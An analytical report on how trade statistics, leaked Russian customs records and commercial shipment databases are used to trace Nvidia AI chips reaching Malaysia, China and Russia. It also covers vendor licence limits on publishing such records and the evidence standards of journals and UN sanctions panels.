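### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Uncertainty about codes also affects some of the best-known figures on AI chips in Southeast Asia. In spring 2025, journalists reported a surge in Taiwanese exports to Malaysia but disagreed about what the goods were.

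Tom's Hardware described $1.87 billion of exports in March as "computer systems". Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an Economist article carried by The Nightly, described almost $2 billion that month as graphics processing units (GPUs). TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave $2.4 billion for computer systems in March and listed GPUs in a separate series.

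| Report | Amount | Description | Code given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | $1.87 billion in March | Computer systems | 8471 |
| Beven | Almost $2 billion in March; $3.6 billion in January–March | Graphics processing units | None |
| TrendForce | $2.4 billion in March | Computer systems | 8471 |
| TrendForce | $2.74 billion in April; $6.45 billion in January–April | GPUs | None |

Subtracting April from TrendForce's four-month GPU total leaves $3.71 billion for the first quarter, close to Beven's $3.6 billion, so the two GPU series probably come from the same Taiwanese data.

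The figures probably come from code 8471.80. Tom's Hardware credits the March figure to Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, and quotes a post in which he identifies "HS84718" as the code with "patterns consistent with AI chips". Taiwan also uses 8471.80 for much of the AI hardware it sends to the United States. If 8471.80 is the right code, Tom's Hardware and Beven are describing the same exports, and TrendForce's larger figure for computer systems may cover all of heading 8471.

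The March 2023 figure of $3.4 million supports the same conclusion, because it seems far too low to cover all the laptops, disk drives and servers that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in a month.

The March 2024 figures don't fit this explanation. Tom's Hardware gives $402 million and TrendForce gives $161 million, but the total for a heading cannot be smaller than the total for one of the codes inside it. One publication may have used the wrong month, or Taiwan may have revised its data. Tom's Hardware writes that Taiwan's trade website allows searches only by four-digit heading. But de Soyres and colleagues had Taiwanese figures for each six-digit code, so a reader could settle the question by looking up 8471 and 8471.80 separately.

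The label matters because readers use it to estimate the number of chips. At Megaspeed's average of $33,800 per accelerator, $1.87 billion would buy about 55,000. If a third of the money went on ordinary equipment, the number would be about 37,000. TrendForce relays a comparison of $5.33 billion of Malaysian imports in February to April with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the quarter, and gives the share as 13 percent, although the division gives 12.4. The comparison assumes that all the money went to Nvidia, but a server's price also covers memory, other parts and assembly, and some of the equipment may have contained no Nvidia chips.

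Beven goes further and treats the surge in exports as support for a lawyer's claim that Chinese companies can easily obtain restricted chips through local subsidiaries. The surge does not show who the buyers were, and American cloud companies were also building data centres in Malaysia.

### How the Federal Reserve measured AI imports

De Soyres and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board handled the uncertainty by adding up trade under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. They left out laptops, which have their own code, and integrated circuits, because 8542.31 mixes AI chips with many others. The total is less sensitive to disagreements like the one between Taiwan and the United States, because moving a board among the three codes does not change it. World trade under the three codes was $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier.

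The total still includes ordinary servers and parts for ordinary computers, as de Soyres and colleagues acknowledge. This is a bigger problem for counting accelerators than for showing how AI investment affects trade, which was their purpose. If trade in ordinary equipment is roughly steady, most of the growth comes from AI hardware even when much of the total does not.

Another Federal Reserve economist chose a much broader definition. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort American ten-digit codes by relevance to AI infrastructure. By this measure, AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown 73 percent since 2023, while other imports grew 3 percent. The model sorted more than 18,000 products, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, and the ones it selected include electrical,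 cooling and telecommunications equipment. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that computing hardware accounts for only about half the total.

Waugh's model classifies codes by their relevance to AI, whereas the vendors' algorithms assign codes to individual shipments. The model can rate 8471.50 as highly relevant, but it cannot identify which servers under that code contain accelerators. The 23 percent figure also includes cooling equipment and transformers, so it would be wrong to describe all of it as "AI chips".

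For Malaysia, the narrower sum would be the better starting point. It would include an accelerator board whether the trader declared it as a part or a unit, and it would include the 72 servers seized in June if the trader had filed them under 8473.30 at their true value. It would miss the October servers if "electric components" referred to a code for electrical goods, and it would miss both shipments if Malaysia's statistics left out goods in transit.

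## Nvidia hardware in Russian customs records

On 5 December 2026, the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an investigation based on Russian import records. Its investigative unit, MOT, found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Petryszyn (2026), in *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) gives the total in dollars. Malaysian customs officers opened the boxes at Kuala Lumpur airport and announced what was in them, but no authority vouches in this way for the Russian records.

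More than 300 companies supplied the products, many of them Chinese and others in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Each supplied about $360,000 worth on average, and most appear in the records only once. Nvidia itself does not ship to Russia, and it did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of the country. Most of the goods were already under US or EU sanctions when they left for Russia.

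### What the $108 million bought

Journalists who repeated the finding describe the products differently. Morales (2026) calls them GPUs in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* calls them chips, and TechSpot calls them hardware. TechSpot, RBC-Ukraine and Petryszyn do not break the total down by product.

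The significance for AI depends heavily on which hardware the $108 million bought. It would buy about 4,300 H100s at $25,000 each, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China, or 216,000 of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, which developers put in robots and drones, at $500 each. It could also have been spent mostly on gaming cards. RBC-Ukraine mentions a separate investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, which found that H100s and H200s had reached Russia through Chinese shell companies, so the total may well include some data-centre hardware.

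The total also depends on what counts as an Nvidia product. Asus and other companies build graphics cards around Nvidia's chips, and a Russian importer might list Asus as the manufacturer. Searching the manufacturer field for Nvidia would miss those cards, but searching the description for "GeForce", Nvidia's gaming brand, would find them.

### A $300 million shipment that ought to be there

An earlier case suggests that Yle's total leaves out a lot of AI hardware. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months. According to TechSpot, the records listed H100s in 998 of the servers, all 1,111 were worth about $300 million, and the exports were legal under India's trade rules. At the average price of $270,000, the 998 servers alone were worth about $269 million, two and a half times Yle's total for nearly five years.

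Both findings can be right, because Yle's figure is a minimum. The simplest explanation is that the Russian importer declared Dell as the manufacturer and Yle searched for Nvidia. In that case, the $108 million excludes servers made by other companies, and most accelerators are shipped inside such servers. Alternatively, the dataset Yle used may lack the declarations for those servers, or the servers may never have cleared Russian customs.

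Anyone with access to the records could distinguish between these explanations by searching for the 1,111 servers under Dell's name. If the servers appear, Yle's total is narrow in scope, but the dataset has passed a demanding test. If they don't, at least one of the two sets of records is incomplete or wrong.

TechSpot does not identify the records behind Bloomberg's figures or the company that supplied them. If the figures came from Russian import records, Yle and Bloomberg may have used copies of the same files. The result would be more informative if they came from Indian export records, because Indian exporters and Russian importers file separate declarations.

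### How Russian records still reach reporters

Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, and later resumed only broad totals. Customs officers still collect declarations, and copies leave the country. Russia has a long-standing black market in government databases, and the copies could come from a customs employee, a broker or someone at another agency with access.

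Reporters have obtained at least two kinds of data. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, Bloomberg obtained classified customs statistics on chip imports in 2023. The statistics identified manufacturers such as Intel and AMD, but not the exporter or the place of purchase. Yle's more detailed data link individual sellers to individual Russian buyers.

Buyers learn little about where such records come from. ImportGenius, for example, sells Russian data without saying which of its sources supplies them. People reading reports based on the records usually learn even less. For an earlier investigation of Finnish exporters, Yle used customs data obtained through an unidentified foreign commercial operator, The Moscow Times (2024) reported that January. Yle also used police files, court documents and a commercial database, which gave its findings some support independent of the operator.

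Yle may have had good reason not to name its supplier, because Russian officials could use the name to find whoever was leaking the records. But withholding the name also makes it harder to catch a supplier who sells bad data.

### Invented, missing and altered records

A dataset with no official original could mislead its users in at least four ways, and a check that catches one problem may not catch another.

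| Problem | Check that could expose it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invented rows | Compare them with the exporter's declaration, invoice and bank records | Invented rows naming exporters that refuse to cooperate |
| Someone released only some rows | Look for shipments already known from other evidence | Shipments known only from the missing rows |
| Someone edited rows later | Compare copies that different buyers obtained on different dates | Changes made before the first sale |
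| Vendors copied one another | Look for shared misspellings, duplicates and missing days | Copies that a vendor has cleaned thoroughly |

Simple checks would expose some invented rows. The last digit of a Russian company's ten-digit tax number is calculated from the other nine, so about nine in ten numbers made up at random are invalid. Russian declaration numbers include the customs office and the date, which should match the rest of the row. A competent forger would pass these checks by copying the details from a real declaration and changing only the goods or the seller.

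Invented rows are harder to hide when a checker compares the data with exporters' documents. If 5 percent of a dataset's rows were invented and a checker obtained the exporters' documents for 60 rows picked at random, the chance of finding at least one invented row would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But someone who wanted to incriminate a particular company would need to add only one row, and in a dataset of 300 rows, a random sample of 60 would include that row only one time in five. A reporter therefore needs to check a company's own shipments before naming it, even if the rest of the dataset has proved accurate.

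Russian officials could plant false rows if they knew that records were leaking. A few fictitious suppliers would embarrass any newspaper that named them and draw attention away from real ones.

Customs records can mislead even when every row is accurate, because a seller can leave some out. If a seller removed every Turkish shipment, the remaining rows would still match the exporters' papers, but China's share of the trade would look too large. Comparing the records with known shipments, such as the Indian servers, helps to reveal omissions. Other countries' export statistics also help, although many suppliers to Russia have reason to lie about the destination.

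A vendor can alter records misleadingly without meaning to. Its software might fill an empty manufacturer field with "Nvidia" because the description mentions GeForce, and a later search for Nvidia products would then count a card that Asus built. An older copy of the row would show the empty field. Publishing a copy's hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered, would let others check that the copy had not changed since that date, but not that its contents were true to begin with.

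Agreement between two vendors doesn't confirm a record if both bought the same leaked file, because they will agree about every false row in it. Shared mistakes are often the best sign of a common source. In nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām* (2026), a Latvian retelling of Yle's investigation, the owner of a Finnish company gives a statement to the International Labour Organization. The owner was almost certainly writing to MOT, Yle's investigative unit, because MOT is also the labour organisation's abbreviation in Russian. The mistake suggests that the Latvian text came from a Russian version of the article. Two customs databases that shared an error this odd would almost certainly have a common source too.

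Even authentic and complete records can be too vague to search. Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95 percent in 2024. But the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023. TechSpot reports that an industry executive suggested the paperwork often omitted the word "processor". Rikor may have bought other brands or used stock already in Russia, but its purchases are a good reason to doubt that the supply of chips had collapsed.

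Russian importers, like Chinese ones, can often declare an Nvidia product openly without breaking local law, because in 2022 Russia legalised imports of many goods without the brand owner's permission. An importer worried about leaks might still leave out the brand or the supplier.

### Checks against Finnish records

Yle named two Finnish companies, and their cases show how much local evidence can add to customs records. One of them, Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, is charged with violating sanctions and denies the charges.

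The company's identity is easy to confirm. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, lists Luminor at an address in Vantaa, with Temin as its owner. A reporter who compares those details with the customs record can be fairly sure the record refers to this Luminor rather than another business with the same name. The OpenSanctions entry doesn't show that Luminor sent Nvidia chips to Mayak.

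A Finnish court had already examined Temin's trade with Russia and, in March 2024, gave him a suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €11,000, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Another of his companies, Siberica, had declared Kazakhstan as the final destination of its shipments, but its internal data showed the goods went to St Petersburg. Prosecutors said he had exported more than 3,500 drones and other goods with military uses to Russia, and asked for up to four years in prison. The court accepted that the goods had passed through Russia but found too little evidence that they had stayed there.

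A Russian import declaration could help show whether goods were destined for Russia, because goods only crossing the country travel under a transit declaration instead. Import declarations would therefore be the most useful records, but Russia will not authenticate them.

In another case, Finnish investigators did establish what happened on the Russian side. Finnish Customs' *Preliminary investigation of aggravated regulation offence completed* (2026) describes a company suspected of exporting 135 trucks and 29 trailers to Russia in 2022 and 2023. The company had declared that the vehicles were going through Russia to Kazakhstan or Türkiye, but investigators found that a Russian truck importer had cleared them through customs in Russia. Finnish Customs doesn't explain how it learned this. If it used leaked records, it could have matched each Russian declaration to a particular Finnish export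 by the vehicles' identification numbers. Nvidia products also have serial numbers, but customs declarations seldom include them.

The evidence against the other Finnish company, Finnlife, is weaker. The records list it as the forwarding agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment to Mayak, so it may never have owned the goods. Petryszyn adds that Finnlife had worked with Luminor on trade with Russia and that Mayak was already its customer, which makes its appearance in the records more believable.

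Finnlife's owner denies violating sanctions and says the goods it carries are not on sanctions lists and have cleared customs in EU countries. That defence may not cover this shipment, which travelled to Russia from Turkey, outside the EU. But nra.lv writes that the owner made the statement earlier, so it may not have been about this shipment.

### Nvidia parts in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes a database of foreign components recovered from Russian weapons. It includes a Jetson Orin module from an S-71M cruise missile, which investigators dated to March 2025, and a Jetson Orin developer kit from a V2U drone. Ukrainian investigators also found a Jetson Orin in a Shahed-type drone shot down in June 2025. TechSpot quotes Nvidia as replying at the time that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups and would stop supplying any distributor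 that broke US export controls.

These parts are physical evidence that Nvidia products reached Russia after the invasion, and accepting it doesn't require trusting a vendor. They barely support the $108 million figure, since a few modules worth perhaps a few thousand dollars could have arrived in someone's luggage. To connect a module to a customs record, an investigator would need Nvidia to trace its serial number to a distributor, and the distributor to identify its customer. The manufacturing date narrows the search a little, because a module made in March 2025 cannot have been in a shipment that cleared customs in 2024.

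### Corroboration and denial

These records are worth using because they have often matched other evidence. A forger would have had to anticipate a great deal of evidence from unrelated sources. Recovered parts, court files and Finnish customs investigations all show restricted goods reaching Russia through intermediaries. Yle's earlier investigation also included letters in which the border patrol of Russia's security service, the FSB, thanked a St Petersburg shipbuilder for delivering goods under EU sanctions.

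Several other investigations based on trade data reached similar conclusions. Re: Russia's *The One-Sided Fence* (2023) cites Nikkei Asia's finding that shipments of American chips through Hong Kong and China grew more than tenfold in a year, to $740 million. The economist Maxim Mironov found that Russian semiconductor imports in 2022 were almost double their pre-war level, according to BHRRC, a group that tracks companies' human rights records. Kossek and Stewart's *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (2024) identifies Hong Kong and China as the main suppliers after the invasion but notes that sources disagree about the scale.

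Some of this agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, because two investigations that bought the same leaked declarations would reach similar conclusions even if the declarations were wrong. Nearly 80 of Yle's suppliers later came under US or EU sanctions, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026). Those sanctions support the customs records only if officials identified the companies from evidence other than the same leaked records.

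Russia can call the whole dataset a forgery without producing any evidence. It has classified its statistics, so refusing to release the originals looks like ordinary policy. Releasing one declaration to disprove an accusation would also invite requests for others. Russia therefore risks very little by denying the records. Outsiders cannot learn much from a denial, because Russia would have reason to make one whether the records were true or false.

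The suppliers' governments, however, hold separate evidence. Turkish customs should have an export declaration for the equipment sent to Mayak. A matching date, weight and value would be much better confirmation than a second vendor's copy of the Russian record. To check shipments from China, a prominent supplier, investigators would need help from a government that has little reason to give it.

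## Publishing a finding when the licence forbids sharing the records

Yle may have kept its supplier's name private to protect someone in Russia. Even when a vendor advertises openly, its subscription terms usually forbid researchers to publish the records or pass them on. Readers then have to judge the finding from what the researchers could, or chose to, describe.

### Fifty shipments and six shipments

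The summary of the September report by C4ADS (2026) gives few details about the 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors. It states their total value of about $13.4 million, the three transit countries, the years 2023 to 2025, and the source, "Southeast Asian trade data". It does not name a vendor, exporter or recipient, or describe any shipment individually. The average value was about $268,000, close to the price of one server with eight accelerators. The shipments could have been fifty single servers, or a few large orders and many small parcels.

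The description of the source is also too narrow, because India, one of the three transit countries, is not in Southeast Asia. The data on shipments through India may come from Indian export records, which are legally riskier to publish than most.

In May 2025, All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group also known as INPACT, published a much smaller finding in more detail. It described six shipments of H100s and A100s (the generation before the H100), worth $642,060 in total. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International, a Hong Kong subsidiary of an electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. In February and March 2025, United Despatch Agent, a Malaysian freight forwarder, sent two consignments to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology by Malaysia Airlines.

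The group doesn't name the source of its trade data or give declaration numbers, and it describes only four of the six consignments it counts. Other people can still investigate what it published. A reporter could ask Etron's parent company, which is listed in Shanghai, about the 24 A100s. Malaysian customs could look for two exports by a named forwarder in two known months.

The group also quotes the labels on the Malaysian consignments, so readers can disagree with its interpretation. One label was "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", which is not a real product, since GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand. The group suggests that someone may have been disguising an H100. But a smuggler hiding an H100 would probably not write "H100" on the form, so a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely. The other label was "A100 GPU baseboard", which the group treats as a single card. Nvidia's A100 baseboards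 hold four or eight accelerators, so the shipment may have been several times larger than readers would assume.

The group's suggestion that the chips may have gone to a Huawei computing centre is weaker. The group could not find the Chengdu company and relied on an address in the city's high-tech zone, where many other companies could have used the chips.

All six shipments fall within the period C4ADS covered and went through two of its three transit countries, so they may be among the 50. Adding the two totals could therefore count $642,060 twice. A list of months and exporters would show whether the shipments overlap.

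C4ADS has sometimes offered to share its evidence on request. Its July 2026 fact sheet from the same investigation, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, gives four examples of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It cites three of them to "C4ADS Data Holdings, available upon request", without a document title, date or number, and the fourth to WireScreen, a commercial database of Chinese companies. Requests for the documents behind those three may well succeed, because they come from the Chinese government and C4ADS probably has no duty to a vendor to keep them confidential.

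Even four examples are enough for a reader to question C4ADS's total. One is a tender, not yet awarded, in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090s. C4ADS counts at least 56 restricted chips procured in the period. If that count includes these 12, more than a fifth of the chips in it had not been bought.

C4ADS (2024) was more guarded about trade records in a statement on its work with The New York Times. It described a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing, but it named neither the company nor the source of the records. A licence could explain why C4ADS didn't name the source, but it could just as easily have withheld the company's name for fear of a libel suit.

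### What four vendors allow

Sayari's *Master Subscription and Services Agreement* (2026) limits customers to internal uses of the data, such as risk management and investigations. Panjiva's *Click Through Services Agreement*, apparently from 2018, bans publication and distribution. Undated terms for PIERS, which still name JOC Group as the licensor, let subscribers pass on "discrete data" in the course of their business but require consent to put licensed data on a website. S&P Global, which owns Panjiva and PIERS, may use newer contracts. Customers can also negotiate their own, and any separate written agreement takes precedence over Panjiva's standard terms.

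ImportYeti, which sells American sea shipment records, offers far more generous terms. In its *Terms of Service* (2026), it promises never to sue customers over what they do with records they buy, including publishing and reselling them. The promise also protects anyone who receives the records from a customer, but it does not cover bulk copies of the whole database.

| | Sayari (2026) | Panjiva (2018) | PIERS (undated) | ImportYeti (2026) |
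|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rows or screenshots | No | No | Individual facts only, and websites need consent | Yes |
| Give an outside checker access | Only consultants working for the customer | No, only named employees | No | Yes, to purchased records |
| Keep data after the subscription ends | Customer-specific reports, and copies for audit or legal purposes | Yes, if stored securely | No right to continue using it | Yes |

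Under these rules, a newspaper that subscribes to PIERS could argue that printing three rows of the data is part of its business, but it would need consent to put the same article online.

It is less clear whether customers may publish totals. A total such as "50 shipments worth $13.4 million" reveals no individual row, but Sayari and Panjiva also forbid customers to create derivative works, and Sayari's definition of confidential information includes a customer's own analyses of confidential material. Read literally, these clauses would rule out much of the research that vendors advertise. WRDS's *Panjiva* (2026), for example, lists academic papers based on the data. Vendors evidently give permission or choose not to object, so they remain free to object when they dislike a finding.

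A finding about the vendor's own errors is the most likely to conflict with the licence. Suppose an analyst checked 200 of Sayari's company matches by hand and found 12 wrong. Knowing about that 6 percent error rate would help other users of the data, but Sayari forbids its customers from running benchmark tests or publishing the results.

Sayari's customers also need written consent to use its name in a public statement, and the existence of the contract is confidential. A report based on such data may therefore be vague about its source because of a contract rather than carelessness.

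A newspaper could hire an outside consultant to check its work in Sayari, as long as the consultant acts solely for the newspaper's benefit and doesn't compete with Sayari. The first condition would rule out an opponent's expert, such as one working for a government the newspaper has accused. Sayari also excludes users who live in countries under a US embargo.

Sayari and Panjiva both let customers hand over records when a court orders it, after giving the vendor a chance to object or ask for restrictions on who sees them. A company that sued a newspaper for libel over an article might therefore see records behind it that readers could not.

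By then the newspaper may no longer have the records. Customers who leave Sayari must erase its data, apart from the exceptions in the table, and may use audit copies only for audit or legal purposes. A search result the newspaper downloaded might count as one of the customer-specific reports it can keep, but the definition is loose, so a careful editor would check before the subscription ended. Panjiva's customers are freer to keep old records, which is useful because vendors revise them.

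Bellingcat says journalists with free access to ImportGenius can request records from countries not yet on its platform. This may be how The New York Times found Megaspeed's Malaysian purchases through a vendor that doesn't list Malaysia. If so, a reader who bought an ordinary subscription to check the $2 billion total might find no Malaysian records.

### Contract, copyright and customs secrecy

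Other laws might forbid publication even if a vendor allowed it. A vendor's contract can also stop the people who signed it from publishing some facts that anyone else may publish.

American sea records are the easiest case because US customs releases them to the public and American copyright law does not protect facts, however much work went into collecting them. The Supreme Court settled the copyright question in 1991 in a case about a telephone directory. A vendor may own copyright in its original text or in a creative arrangement of records, but not in the fact that a ship delivered forty crates to a named company.

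A contract can still restrict what a subscriber does with such facts. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. But a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. An analyst could use a vendor's database to find an American shipment, order the official file for that day from customs, and publish the record from that file. This would not work for Malaysian records, because there is no official file to order.

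The European Union also has a database right, which protects a company's investment in collecting data even where copyright does not apply. It stops others from taking a substantial part of a database, and a handful of rows would not normally count as substantial. The right belongs to database makers based in the EU, so American vendors generally can't rely on it.

Customs secrecy laws are harder to avoid than licence terms because they can apply to people who have never signed a contract, and a vendor can't waive them. India's Section 135AA, for example, can make it a crime to publish shipment details that identify the trader. All Eyes on Wagner named a Mumbai company, Beehive Tech Solutions, as a supplier of A100s to Malaysian companies, using data it described as imports into Malaysia. Publishing an Indian export declaration for the same sale would reveal much the same facts but carry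 more legal risk. The risk of prosecution would probably be greater for a reporter in Mumbai than for a publisher in Paris.

ImportGenius describes its American data as public and its data from other countries as "legally obtained and proprietary" in its *Frequently asked questions*. The company is assuring customers that it acquired the foreign records legally, but not that the countries they came from allow publication.

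ImportGenius' *Search global import and export records* also advertises the data as admissible in US federal court. Admissibility means that the court can consider a record, but the other side can still argue that it is wrong. The claim is therefore not evidence of accuracy, especially for countries whose officials would not authenticate the record.

### UN Comtrade's rules for national totals

National trade statistics are much easier to share because they contain no company names. UN Comtrade, the United Nations database that UNCTAD used for its gold study, has different rules for original figures and figures that a user has transformed. Users who add countries' figures together, fill in missing values or calculate a new indicator can publish the results without paying a distribution fee, but they must keep a premium subscription.

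Anyone who gives non-subscribers more than 100,000 original records, or charges for access to them, must pay for a licence to distribute them. A free, non-profit website can display the original figures without paying. Social Science Data Editors, a group that advises journals on checking data and code, cites the same 100,000-record limit.

A study of chip smuggling could stay far below that limit. Comparing Chinese and Malaysian server statistics over two years requires one figure a month from each country, or 48 records for one commodity code. Covering ten codes and five trading partners for each country would take 2,400 records. If the figures were in Comtrade, the analyst could publish all of them without paying for a distribution licence.

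The data editors also provide a template letter for authors who want to confirm that they may publish Comtrade figures. The author in the example plans to share about 55,000 records, but the journal's data editor has still recommended getting written permission. The letter explains that telling readers to download the data themselves would be less reliable, because readers could make mistakes or a small change to a file or variable name could break the author's code.

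Transformed data are easier to share but can be less useful to a critic. Social Science Data Editors lists BACI, a version of Comtrade by the French research centre CEPII, as free to redistribute. CEPII reconciles the importer's and exporter's figures into a single estimate for each trade flow. This helps most research, but it removes the difference between the two figures that a smuggling study would try to explain.

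### How economics journals handle restricted data

Many economists use tax records or purchased company data that they cannot publish, so economics journals have developed ways to check work that relies on such data. Authors usually provide their code and any data they can share. For the rest, they write a data availability statement that explains who holds the data, which version they used, and how another researcher could get access.

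For a paper using Panjiva, the statement might give the vendor, the files, the download date, the search filters and the price. A reader could then see, for instance, that a search stopped in April, and would know what to buy to extend it. WRDS listed Panjiva as a new dataset in May 2026, so some researchers can now get the records through their universities. According to WRDS, the data cover about 40 percent of world goods trade by value.

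Basic counts also help a second researcher confirm that they have the same data. *A Path-Based Approach to Analyzing the Global Liner Shipping Network* (LaRock, Xu and Eliassi-Rad, 2021) uses Alphaliner, a proprietary database, to study container-ship routes. It reports that the 2015 data contain 1,622 routes, 1,416 of which end at the port where they began. Another Alphaliner customer who found 1,590 routes would know to look for a different version or a missing file before questioning the results.

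Published code shows what the authors did after they downloaded the data. If they had counted an "A100 GPU baseboard" as one accelerator, a reader could find that line of code, change the number to eight and recalculate the total. The code would not show searches typed into a vendor's website, so the authors need to record those separately. ImportGenius, for example, offers standardised importer names only in its US import data, so someone repeating a search of another country's records would need every spelling the authors tried.

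A journal's data editor may be able to run the code on the real data, depending on the licence. A table kept by Social Science Data Editors lists whether authors may publish each dataset and whether they may share it privately with a journal. For WRDS, the entries are "No" and "Possibly". For IPUMS International, both are "No", because agreements with the organisations that supplied the data prohibit sharing it with third parties. An editor who gets access can check that the author's data and code produce the published numbers, and would catch a total that someone had typed incorrectly or calculated with an older version of the code.

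If the journal can't get access to the records, an organisation that already has it may be able to run the code. The French agency cascad certifies research in this way, including work based on confidential data. Certification helps when readers have no reason to trust the author, but the certifier checks only whether the data and code produce the result, not whether the data are true.

Authors can also publish synthetic data, which are invented rows with the same fields as the real ones and often similar patterns. Anyone can use them to test the code. For example, if someone entered the same invented declaration twice and the code counted it twice, they would have found a mistake in how it handles duplicates. But synthetic data cannot confirm the published total, because they don't record real shipments.

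Researchers who want to share an extract from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, must deposit it in the survey's own repository. A shipment-record vendor could similarly store the rows behind a published finding. The vendor would still control who saw them, and checkers would know they were looking at the rows the author had used.

All these procedures start with the data the vendor supplied, so none of them tests whether the vendor copied the original declarations correctly. Suppose the Vietnamese declaration for Etron's October shipment listed 6 A100s, but the vendor's copy listed 16. An author adding the earlier shipment of 8 would report 24 accelerators when the true total was 14. A data editor who ran the author's code on the same file would also get 24, and so would a certifier.

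Downloading the data again would reveal a wrong row only if the vendor had corrected it in the meantime. Otherwise, someone would need the original declaration, the buyer's purchase records or a copy that another vendor had obtained separately. An economist studying thousands of companies can often tolerate a few wrong rows because they barely affect the average. All Eyes on Wagner based its finding on six shipments, so a single wrong row could change it substantially.

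## How treaty and sanctions bodies use trade data

Unlike economics journals, which check results for readers who mostly have no stake in them, sanctions and treaty bodies have to persuade governments, often including the one they accuse. Much of their evidence is also confidential. Their rules for North Korean sanctions, nuclear equipment and toxic chemicals show what officials accept as proof of a shipment and what they treat only as a reason to ask questions.

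### The North Korea panel's standard of evidence

From 2009 to 2024, a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. 須江 (2024), the panel's former nuclear specialist, recalls in *解散に至った国連北朝鮮専門家パネル回顧録* that it had eight members, from the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia, South Korea, Singapore and Japan. The UN Secretary-General assigned each member a field, one of which was customs and export controls. For the nuclear work, 須江 discussed satellite images with outside analysts, searched databases of companies and research papers, and from 2022 travelled abroad to gather information.

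The panel could not force anyone to hand over documents. It took its evidentiary standard from a 2006 report by a Security Council working group (S/2006/997), which recommends that sanctions experts rely on documents they have verified and, where possible, on what they have seen themselves. The report also recommends that experts seek independent confirmation of what other people tell them, let the people and governments they plan to name respond before publication, and protect sources whom publication would endanger.

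These recommendations are not binding. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council "takes note with interest" of the report's methods and asks its subsidiary bodies to take note as well. According to the *Compendium* of a later review of UN sanctions, some of the expert group members consulted called the 2006 report useful guidance. But they still wanted clear, public methods for weighing evidence, partly because governments might share more information if they knew how the experts would use it.

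Quantities were especially hard to prove to this standard. The Security Council had limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. The United States argued that tankers had delivered far more, and gave the UN Panel of Experts images, data and calculations for its 2020 report. The report also records a request for "more conclusive evidence". A photograph can show a tanker at a North Korean pier but not how full it is. For example, thirty tankers with a capacity of 40,000 barrels each would deliver 1.2 million barrels if full, but only 400,000, which is within the limit, if a third full. Customs records could not settle the question, because smugglers had not declared the disputed deliveries.

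### Trade recorded with the wrong Korea

The panel also searched published customs statistics for trade that the sanctions ban. If a government's own tables show that its companies sold machinery to North Korea, the government cannot easily dismiss the evidence as coming from a hostile source.

NK News reported that a draft of one panel report listed 46 countries believed to have traded banned goods, such as coal, iron and steel, with North Korea in 2021. At least ten of them told the panel that the data contained entry errors. Several others argued that the resolutions did not ban the goods in question, and NK News thought they might be right.

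The best-known data-entry error is choosing North Korea instead of South Korea. Their country codes are KP and KR, and their formal names, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the Republic of Korea, are easy to confuse in a drop-down list. Even a tiny error rate would matter, because South Korea imports far more than North Korea, roughly $600 billion of goods a year. If exporters chose the wrong Korea for one dollar in every 10,000, trade statistics would show $60 million of sales to North Korea that never happened. A search for very rare trade will therefore find many mistakes, even in good data.

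A government that says its trade statistics contain an error should be able to prove it. Suppose a country's statistics show $40,000 of pumps going to North Korea in May, but its government says they went to South Korea. South Korea's import figures may not help, because $40,000 would be hard to detect in a monthly total of several million. The original export declaration would be much better evidence. If it names a buyer in Seoul and the port of Busan, the government's explanation is convincing. Only the accused government has that declaration, so the panel depended on its cooperation both to confirm a breach and to rule one out.

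Analysts cannot detect the opposite error from trade statistics. When a smuggler falsely declares South Korea as the destination of a shipment to North Korea, the shipment adds slightly to South Korea's huge legitimate trade and does not appear in North Korea's figures.

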